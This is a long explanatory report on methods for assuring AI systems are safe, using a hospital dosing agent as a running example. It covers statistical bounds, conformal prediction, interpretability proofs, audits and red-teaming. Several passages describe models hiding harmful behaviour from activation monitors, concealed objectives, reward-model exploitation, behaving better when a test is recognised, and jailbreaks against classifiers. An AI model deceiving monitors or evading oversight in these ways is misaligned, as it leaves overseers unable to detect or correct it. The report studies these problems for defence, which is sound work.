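Both methods work best when rare failures resemble common ones. If the hospital's agent orders an overdose only when a prompt contains one obsolete abbreviation, and no sampled prompt does, the trend from the sample doesn't reflect that risk. Nazeri and colleagues classify both methods, and several later ones, as empirical estimates with no theoretical guarantee of accuracy. A forecast from these methods isn't an upper limit on the failure rate, though it may still be the best number available for planning.

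Nazeri and colleagues' own result, from July 2026, is a true bound, but only a lower one, and it covers a single prompt. A language model chooses each token at random, using probabilities it calculates, so one prompt can lead to many different replies. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies, which gave a lower bound of zero. The new method steers the model towards harmful replies, collects the ones it finds, and adds up their probabilities under the model's normal settings. If it found two harmful replies with probabilities of 3 and 2 in a million, the total chance of harm would be at least 5 in a million.

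This result has no sampling error, so it is certain as long as the program that labels replies as harmful is correct. It can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful replies.

### Simpler changes earn tighter bounds

A supplier with few graded cases may want to use all of them for training, which leaves none for a test. It can't apply the 3/n formula to the training cases, because training has already fitted the model to them. But the correction for testing twenty versions suggests a way around this. Choosing among N versions changes the bound for a clean run from 3/n to (3 + ln N)/n, and the logarithm grows slowly. If training makes a change that fits into b bits, there are at most 2^b such changes. A model with no errors on n training cases then has a true error rate of at most about

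(3 + 0.69b)/n,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A change with a short description therefore earns a tighter bound than one with a long description.

PAC-Bayes bounds develop this idea. Before seeing the data, the researcher divides the allowance for error among all possible changes and gives the simpler ones larger shares. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, published in November, applied such a bound to safety judges, which are language models that decide whether another model's answers are safe. In one of its equivalent forms, the certified error rate is the largest r for which

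kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ [0.69b + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)] / n.

Here r̂ is the error rate on the training cases, and b includes a few extra bits to mark where the description ends. The left side measures how surprising the training result would be if the true rate were r:

kl(r̂ ‖ r) = r̂ ln(r̂/r) + (1 − r̂) ln((1 − r̂)/(1 − r)).

The researchers trained five judges on four sets of labelled answers. They first used LoRA, a standard method that trains small sets of extra numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. On the largest set, of about 300,000 answers, these numbers took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. The bounds for LoRA were vacuous on every set. The researchers then used a far more compact method, which for one judge with 8 billion parameters needed only 80 bits, enough to store ten letters of text.

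| Data set | Training cases | LoRA: measured errors | Compact method: measured errors | Compact method: certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The ranges cover the five judges, and the measured errors come from separate test data. With 300,000 cases, the certified limit is barely above the measured rate, which is impressive for a bound calculated from training data. With 792 cases, it is about twice the measured rate. In every row, though, the judges with a useful guarantee made more mistakes than the judges without one. The worst case was a small judge on Aegis, whose error rate rose from about 12% to 28%. A company that wanted the safest judge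 rather than the most certifiable one would choose LoRA.

Setting some cases aside as a test could also give a guarantee for the LoRA judge. Lamb and colleagues found that this gave tighter bounds than the PAC-Bayes method once they reserved about 10% of the cases in the two small sets, or 1% in Aegis. The PAC-Bayes bound is most useful when labelled cases are so scarce that losing a tenth of them would hurt the judge's training. Unlike a test result, it also offers some explanation of why a model does well on new cases.

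The certificate applies only while four things stay the same: the model whose answers the judge evaluates, the decoding procedure that selects that model's words, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the distribution of prompts that users send. A developer who rewrites the system prompt needs a new certificate, even if the judge hasn't changed. The error rate also combines two kinds of mistake, so a judge with a certified limit of 17% might miss many harmful answers or might mostly raise false alarms.

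### Sets of answers, and declining to answer

Conformal prediction adjusts how many answers a model offers without changing the model itself. For each question, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

For example, suppose a hospital already knows the correct doses for 99 patients. The method scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the correct dose, so a high score means the agent found that dose unlikely. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the method keeps every dose whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new patient is like the others, the score of their correct dose is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90 and the set includes that dose. In general, with n known cases and a permitted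 miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The argument requires no knowledge of how the model works or how good it is. A poor model produces larger sets, which may be less useful. For example, a set of every possible dose always contains the right one but doesn't help anyone choose it. The argument does require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the known cases and the new one together wouldn't change their joint probability. The 90% is also an average, so the prediction sets could contain the right dose for 100% of routine patients but only 50% of unusual ones.

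Conformal risk control adapts the method to systems that must give one answer or none. The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. The hospital uses known cases to choose the threshold so that, with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate among the answers given is at most α.

Sometimes no useful threshold exists. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the smallest share of cases that a system must decline. If it would be wrong on a fraction μ of all cases, and μ is above the target α, that share is at least

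(μ − α)/(1 − α).

A system that gets 24% of cases wrong must decline at least 15.6% of all cases to bring its error rate on the rest down to 10%. That minimum is enough only if the system would have got every declined case wrong. Real confidence scores are much less accurate at identifying errors, so real systems have to decline more.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, with targets of 20% or less. The simplest bound certified 51 of them and the best certified 80. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data. Most of them involved easy tasks, such as extracting fields from structured text, where the models were wrong about 3% of the time. No combination was certified on a set of factual questions that the models got wrong about 80% of the time.

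A system can also fail certification because the sample is too small. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used 200 questions to set thresholds for each of eleven models on two tasks. Three of the 22 model-task pairs passed with an error limit of 20%, and none passed with a limit of 10%. The best model was wrong on only about 8% of the science questions in a much larger test, which is within the 10% limit, but 200 questions were too few to prove it.

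### When new cases differ from the tests

In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), Hu and Su describe an experiment in which exchangeability failed although the questions stayed the same. They set conformal thresholds for four open models, each answering multiple-choice questions alone, and coverage was 90% as intended. They then showed each model the same kind of questions with an invented conversation in which several other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell to 74%. When the invented systems disagreed with one another or agreed on the right answer, coverage rose slightly.

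Coverage fell further on some questions than the average showed. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and looked at the questions on which its confidence had barely met the threshold. Coverage on these targeted questions fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker could find such questions without knowing the right answers, by picking the tenth of questions on which the system reported the least confidence. This could cut coverage on that tenth from 92% to 52%. If the attacker left all other questions alone, overall coverage would fall only from 90% to 86%, which a hospital watching the average might not notice.

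These were older models with at most 9 billion parameters in the main tests, and their susceptibility varied widely. One kept its overall coverage at 90%, although its coverage still fell on the targeted questions. The largest model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, was the most confident and did worse than most of the others. The exact percentages may not apply to current systems. But the experiment shows that a guarantee for a model working alone doesn't extend to the same model in a group. This matters because hospitals may well connect several agents.

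A bound can also fail when the task changes. Shen took thresholds that had kept five models within a 20% error limit on science questions and applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Their stated confidence had stayed high while their accuracy fell.

Adversaries break the sampling condition because they choose their cases. An overdose rate of 0.1% is an average, and all the overdoses could come from one rare kind of order that goes wrong every time. Anyone who discovers that kind of order can send it repeatedly. Attackers can also retry. If a guardrail misses 10% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 40 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9^40, or about 98.5%.

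Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails against repeated attempts, which their guarantee doesn't cover. A guardrail certified at 10% missed at most 7% of attacks, even when the attacker had 100 tries. Another, built with a standard method that maximises average performance, missed 80% after 40 tries. The certified guardrail did much better than its guarantee required, but it also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the ordinary test.

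Even without an attacker, a system's failure rate can exceed its bound when the mix of people it serves changes. Suppose the hospital's agent orders overdoses for 0.05% of adults and 1% of children, and children make up 5% of the test cases. The overall rate is 0.0975%, just under the supplier's limit of 0.1%. If the hospital opens a children's ward and their share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 0.335%, though the rate for each group stays the same. In tests reported in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), changing the mix of questions caused standard risk control to exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

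A model update breaks the condition more directly, because the tests were run on a different model. The new version may be better on average but worse on some orders. Its confidence scores may also have shifted, so a threshold chosen for the old version would let through different cases.

### Restoring the guarantee

The simplest repair is to draw a new sample under the new conditions and recalculate the bound, which fully restores the guarantee until the next change. If the supplier updates the agent every week and the hospital writes 1,000 orders a day, collecting 3,000 orders takes three days, so the hospital would have no current bound for almost half of each week.

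If only the mix of users changes, setting a separate threshold for each group can help. Salem and colleagues found no violations in 500 trials with this method for two of three models on one set of questions. They note that the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which is 3/n again. The share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, and on a harder set one of the two declined every question. The method also can't protect a group that was missing from the original sample.

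Recalibration works less well against an adversary. When Hu and Su reset the thresholds using questions that came with the false conversations, coverage returned to 90%. But the sets of answers grew so large that the system could act without a person on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% originally. Recalibration also requires the hospital to know in advance what kind of pressure the attacker will apply, and the attacker can change it afterwards.

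Anytime-valid methods update the evidence after every case instead of relying on one fixed sample. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose language model learns from new records every week, and whose contract allows at most 5% of its released answers to fail a rule-based check. Their method resembles a series of bets that the error rate is below 5%. A simplified version starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.025 after each correct answer and by 0.525 after each error. If errors really occur 5% of the time, the expected multiplier is

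0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average. If errors are more common, it tends to shrink. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. When it does reach 20, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

An ordinary test requires the hospital to fix the number of cases beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes it more likely that the system passes by luck. The bets let the hospital check after every answer and stop whenever it likes, but they require more cases. In this example, the system must give 122 correct answers in a row, compared with 59 for a fixed test.

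The bets remain valid when the model changes between answers, but a stake built up on last month's model is mostly evidence about that model. Khosravi and Huo therefore assume that the error rate at a given threshold drifts only slightly before the method restarts its bets. They also assume that raising the confidence threshold never makes errors more common. Even under these assumptions, their theorem limits the error rate to 5% plus an allowance that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The limit is therefore loosest at the start, even though a cluster of early failures would already break the contract in their own example.

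Kotte tried a related monitor on 16 cases in which a system moved to a data set it had not been calibrated on. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 cases with a fixed threshold and in none with the monitor. The monitor needed to be given the correct answer to every question, including those the system declined. Kotte also proves that if feedback comes only from the answers a system gives, no method can guarantee the target against arbitrary changes unless it stops answering altogether. Using the monitor on the hospital's wards would therefore require a pharmacist to work out the correct dose for every patient, including those whose orders the agent withheld, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

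## Arguments from looking inside a model

Statistical bounds rely only on a model's outputs, so they can miss a failure that no sampled case triggers, such as an overdose caused by one obsolete abbreviation. Interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, might reveal such a failure before it happens. Researchers with access to a network can read its parameters, most of which are called weights, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Working out what these numbers do is harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the step-by-step method a network uses.

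People use this work to support three different claims. Suppose the hospital's supplier has studied the inside of its agent. The supplier might use what it learned about how the agent chooses doses to prove a limit on the agent's overdose rate. It might use the same knowledge to estimate the rate without a proof. Or it might report that its researchers searched the network and saw no sign of an intention to harm patients.

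### Better explanations, shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the first approach on a very small transformer trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and the copies were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The simplest way to prove a copy's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and adding a fifth number to each list would multiply the number of cases by 64.

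Studying the weights revealed a shortcut. The network has one attention head, which divides its attention among the four numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, and the order of the list hardly matters. Even in the list 63, 62, 62, 62, the largest number therefore gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention.

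To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers:

1. wrote a program that calculates a score from a network's weights;
2. proved mathematically that, for any network of this design, the score never exceeds the true accuracy;
3. ran the program on each trained network.

The mathematical proof and the record of the run together show that the network is at least as accurate as its score. The explanation only guides the design of the program, so a mistaken explanation can lower the score but can't invalidate the proof.

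One program relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that if the network is right on certain simple lists, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. The simple lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Another program goes further by grouping together all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for them.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
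|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder treatment of how parts of the network combine | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are equally long, but one uses a better explanation. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to a score when the last number is odd and nothing when it is even, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can only guarantee a total of at least 0, because it treats the last number as even for the first part and odd for the second. Knowing which parts depend on which numbers makes it possible to avoid some of this underestimate.

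Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network and gave looser bounds. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Some strategies proved almost nothing. For example, one gave a lower bound on accuracy of about 0.0003%, when random guessing would be right about 1.6% of the time.

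The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of numbers together. Replacing their product with a simple approximation causes only a small error. Approximating each table separately would shorten the proof, but the proof would then have to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the accuracy bound became uninformative.

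In practice, such errors mostly cancel. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the cancellation must allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation that a person could understand.

### Extending the proofs

That transformer lacked the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that language models use between attention layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that have one and that add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had checked what this layer does by trying all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons act like thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve:

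∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency the network has learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right side is largest when c = a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The researchers could then bound the approximation error by examining the weights, without running the layer on every pair.

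A failed proof can also expose a flawed explanation. Two research groups had given conflicting explanations of how small networks combine reorderings of five objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tested one of these explanations and their own new one on 100 networks. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that followed it. They calculated the margin by which the correct answer scored above the best wrong answer in the idealised network, and how much the real network could differ from it. Wherever the margin was larger than the difference, the real network had to be right.

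The researchers could not prove an accuracy above 0% for any network using the older explanation. With the new one, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave no guarantee above 0%, and the researchers found that many of these networks didn't work as it described.

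The usual way to test an explanation is to alter parts of a network and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Wu and colleagues did this on a network where they knew the older explanation was false, and the results still supported it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite the conflict as a reason to adopt systematic standards for choosing between explanations, and they consider compact proofs a promising one. Jaburi worked on both papers. A vacuous bound is weaker evidence, though, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof may have used it inefficiently.

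All these proofs required people to work out each network by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to automate the work with a crosscoder, a second network that redescribes activations across many layers as a short list of features. A feature is a pattern that researchers can often label with a concept. The paper limits the error after layer l by

ε_l ≤ K_l · ε_(l−1) + n_l,

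where K_l is the most that layer l can magnify an existing error and n_l is the new error it adds. If each of 20 layers could triple an error, a small error in the first layer could grow about 3.5 billion times. The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained useful bounds for single MLP layers, but the bounds for the whole model were vacuous.

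### Proofs about the explanation itself

Researchers often explain larger models using a replacement network, which imitates part of the model with features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined how reliable these replacements are when someone rewords the input. In their example, a safety auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks a request. After a small rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

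They measured this for five families of open models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered the score in the least stable layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the score fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. A score of 0.05 means that only about two of the 20 features stayed on the list. A more determined attacker might find rewordings that lower the scores further.

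Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a replacement can differ from the model, mainly for GPT-2. They used the same kind of verifier that certifies image classifiers. Each proof covers a continuous region around the activations produced by a set of rewordings. In the first layer, the largest possible difference was about as big as the change that the rewordings caused in the model. The difference grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that loose bounds were not the only cause.

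Training one replacement with the verifier's help cut its limit by about 90%. But only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym changes. The proofs also cover each layer separately, and the regions are still too small to link into a proof about the whole model.

These results mostly weaken the case for relying on feature labels, but they give a way to measure progress. There are also proofs about other kinds of explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) certifies that a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs. The researchers tested this on vision models.

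### Estimates that assume independence

If unexplained errors usually cancel, one could assume that they do and accept an estimate instead of a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has worked on this idea for years. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If nothing is known about how two events are related, estimate

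P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For example, a number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 9 near 10,000. If x and x + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about 1 time in 85. The true figure is about 30% higher, mainly because when x is odd, x + 2 is also odd, and so more likely to be prime.

The same rule gives a 1 in 85 chance that x and x + 1 are both prime, and it predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many such pairs exist. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Noticing this connection between the numbers shows that the estimate was completely wrong. Heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them even if every step was reasonable, whereas no later discovery can overturn a correct proof.

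Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and assume independence when it has no reason not to. In 2022 they knew of no program that met all their requirements. Their best candidate tracked how quantities in a computation vary together and treated unknown relationships as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance of Y with each of the others is 0.9. If the program assumes that X and Z are unrelated, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

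6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can never be negative.

Such estimates are also hard to use as assurance because a true argument can make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. A supplier could therefore present only the true facts that make its agent look safe, whereas a proof holds no matter who chose its steps.

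Heuristic estimates are attractive because they might give probabilities for failures too rare to sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ cases, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. However, if one hidden cause produces all three conditions, the true probability of the catastrophe could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

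ARC has made progress on a simple version of the problem. In 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could measure, with an error under 30%.

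These networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates complicated relationships between neurons that the method doesn't track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it a roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

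Even if ARC succeeds, the result would give a different kind of assurance from a compact proof. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be as big as the network itself and possibly just as incomprehensible to people. A program would use the explanation to estimate the network's rate of catastrophe. ARC hopes to train models until that estimate is acceptably low, but this training would also reward a model for exploiting any mistake in the estimator. The estimator would therefore have to remain reliable even when models are trained against it.

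### "We looked and found nothing"

AI companies already make the third kind of claim. Anthropic's finding of "no evidence" of dangerous hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed, came from an assessment of this general type. To get from such a search to the conclusion that a model has no deceptive goal, one needs to assume that

- the model represents deception or the goal in a form that the tools can find;
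- a detector developed on known examples also works in new situations;
- nothing in training has taught the model to hide the signs.

How much a clean search should reassure anyone depends on how often it would have found a real problem. Suppose the chance of a deceptive goal was q before the search, and the search finds a share s of such goals and raises no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance is

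q(1 − s)/(1 − qs).

If q is 10%, the chance falls to about 0.6% when s is 95%, but only to about 5% when s is 50%. Nobody knows s for goals that arise naturally in an advanced model, so researchers estimate it by planting problems and seeing whether others can find them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but couldn't see its weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the exercise doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed. Success with one planted goal is also weak evidence of what share of naturally arising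 goals a search would find.

A linear probe takes less computation. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them in more realistic settings, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers still judged it inadequate as a robust defence. Because the probe detects deception in a reply, it could also miss a model that has a hidden goal but no present reason to lie.

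The assumption that the tools can find the relevant concept is hard to check. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network can imitate a model accurately and still have no feature for some unsafe concept, so an auditor would never see that concept. They also cite work in which two replacement networks learned different features from the same model and data, which means that the features an auditor finds depend partly on the tool.

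Experiments show that a model's activations can hide what it is doing. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) designed attacks that made a model produce harmful answers while its activations looked harmless. Some of the attacks cut the share of harmful answers that a monitor caught from 100% to zero and still succeeded 90% of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding the activations made the model perform worse. Because these attacks were deliberate, they don't show that ordinary training has the same effect. But a developer who trains a model to avoid setting off a probe may teach it to hide harmful behavior from the probe rather than stop it.

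Internal checks can also reveal problems that don't show in a model's behaviour. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when it suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, which made the model's good behaviour in tests less reassuring. A positive finding like this is usually easier to trust than a search that finds no problems, because other researchers can investigate a specific pattern and see what happens when they change it.

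### Amodei and Nanda

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for relying on such checks in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and set a target of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. In this view, interpretability is valuable because it could test a model's alignment independently of the training meant to produce it. The test would stop being independent if developers trained the model to pass it.

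Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the next month with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argued that current tools leave too much of a model unexplained to show that something is absent, and that the methods may stop working on more capable systems. Nanda did not think behavioural tests would be reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

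The case for combining behavioural tests with an internal search is sound but easy to overstate, because both might miss the same deceptive models, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. We therefore can't simply multiply their miss rates to get the chance that both miss a deceptive model.

The two positions later moved somewhat closer. Nanda's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it would put less effort into fully reverse-engineering models and more into methods that help with measurable safety tasks. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) still gave interpretability an important role, alongside better training, monitoring and rules for the industry. The evidence so far favours Nanda on reliability. Searches have found planted problems, but nobody has shown that they would find most of the problems that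 matter in a frontier model.

If the hospital's supplier reports that its search found no faults, the hospital should ask what share of planted faults the same search found, whether the supplier had trained the agent against any of the detectors, and what kinds of fault the search covered. A deception probe would probably miss an overdose caused by an agent reading a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, because the agent would be making an honest mistake.

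## What red-teaming covers

The hospital's fourth supplier offered a report from a red team that had failed to trick the supplier's agent into ordering an overdose. Red-teaming is a search for failures. Testers act as attackers or set up situations where a system might misbehave without any attacker.

If one of the testers had succeeded, the supplier would know for certain that the agent can order an overdose. A clean result shows only that these people, with their skill, time and access, did not cause the failures they were aiming for. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues rank ordinary testing in the lower half of their scale for verifiers.

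Red-teamers can reach opposite conclusions about a system depending only on what they have access to. In October 2026 SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI models, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with full safeguards refused a set of requests about evading biological screening. But an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused, so the filters accounted for almost all the refusals. Testers with access only to the full product would have found no problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set, though this is weaker evidence about how it would handle other requests.

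### Four meanings of coverage

Red-team coverage is how much of the space of possible failures or attacks a testing effort has searched. *Science of Safe AI* lists the lack of adequate coverage metrics as one weakness of testing. People measure coverage in at least four different ways.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of listed hazards that the testers checked. If a hospital lists 40 dangerous drugs and the testers check 30 of them, they have covered 75% of the list, but that figure leaves out any hazard that nobody listed.

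Another measure of coverage is the share of possible inputs tested. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, so any testing effort covers practically none of them. This measure is useful only if testers can sort inputs into groups that the model treats alike, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for language models.

A third measure is the share of known attack types that a system resists. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an automated test with 10,000 prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks. A model with Anthropic's new safeguards blocked over 95% of the prompts, compared with 14% without them. People still defeated the safeguards within a week when Anthropic opened them to the public.

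The last measure compares the testers' effort with the effort a real attacker would make. It is the most informative one for deliberate attacks, but it requires guessing the attacker's resources, which is harder when the attacker can use AI agents. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that agents' measured abilities change when testers raise the usual limits on computing power.

### Estimating the failures nobody found

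Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts on the hospital's agent and find 12 kinds of failure. Four kinds appear exactly once, two appear exactly twice, and the rest appear more often. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind:

kinds seen once / attempts = 4/1,000 = 0.4%.

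The reasoning is that if many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably others that have just failed to appear. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of unseen kinds as at least

(kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 16/4 = 4.

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, can estimate how many kinds of failure red-teaming has missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 12 kinds of failure and a second team finds 10, 8 of which the first team also found. The first team therefore seems to have found about 80% of all the kinds, which suggests a total of 12/0.8 = 15. The two teams have found 14 between them, so about one remains.

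Now suppose another 35 kinds of failure appear only with a technique neither team knows. None of the numbers above would change, so the estimates would still be one to four missing failures, when the true number was 36.

Both methods assume, as statistical bounds do, that future attempts will resemble past ones. Attackers break this assumption by trying something different and repeating whatever works. Fixing the known failures also changes the system, so the old counts may no longer apply.

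Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models is a real case with a similar logic. After the first search missed an incident, the company widened it to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan for signs of internet access, followed by Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A simple capture-recapture calculation would estimate 4 × 4/4 = 4 incidents in total, with none missing. The result is reassuring, but the searches were not independent, because both relied on AI to recognise an incident and Anthropic knew about all four before it began the second.

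### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures from one effort to red-team its constitutional classifiers. These are AI models that monitor another model's conversations and block dangerous content, in this case information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what to allow and forbid. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

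*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the closed test. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Each received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. To succeed, a jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

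None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine contained answers to more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

One report seemed to succeed because an error in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had triggered. The researchers did not count this report against the classifiers, but a real attacker could have exploited the error, which is a reason to test the whole system.

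The tested version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so nobody could have used it as a product.

The programmer Simon Willison criticised the success criterion because he thought a partial jailbreak, which worked on only some of the questions, would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues defend the criterion by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, and it ignores the possibility that someone who gets six good answers from an AI model may find the other four elsewhere, such as in a library.

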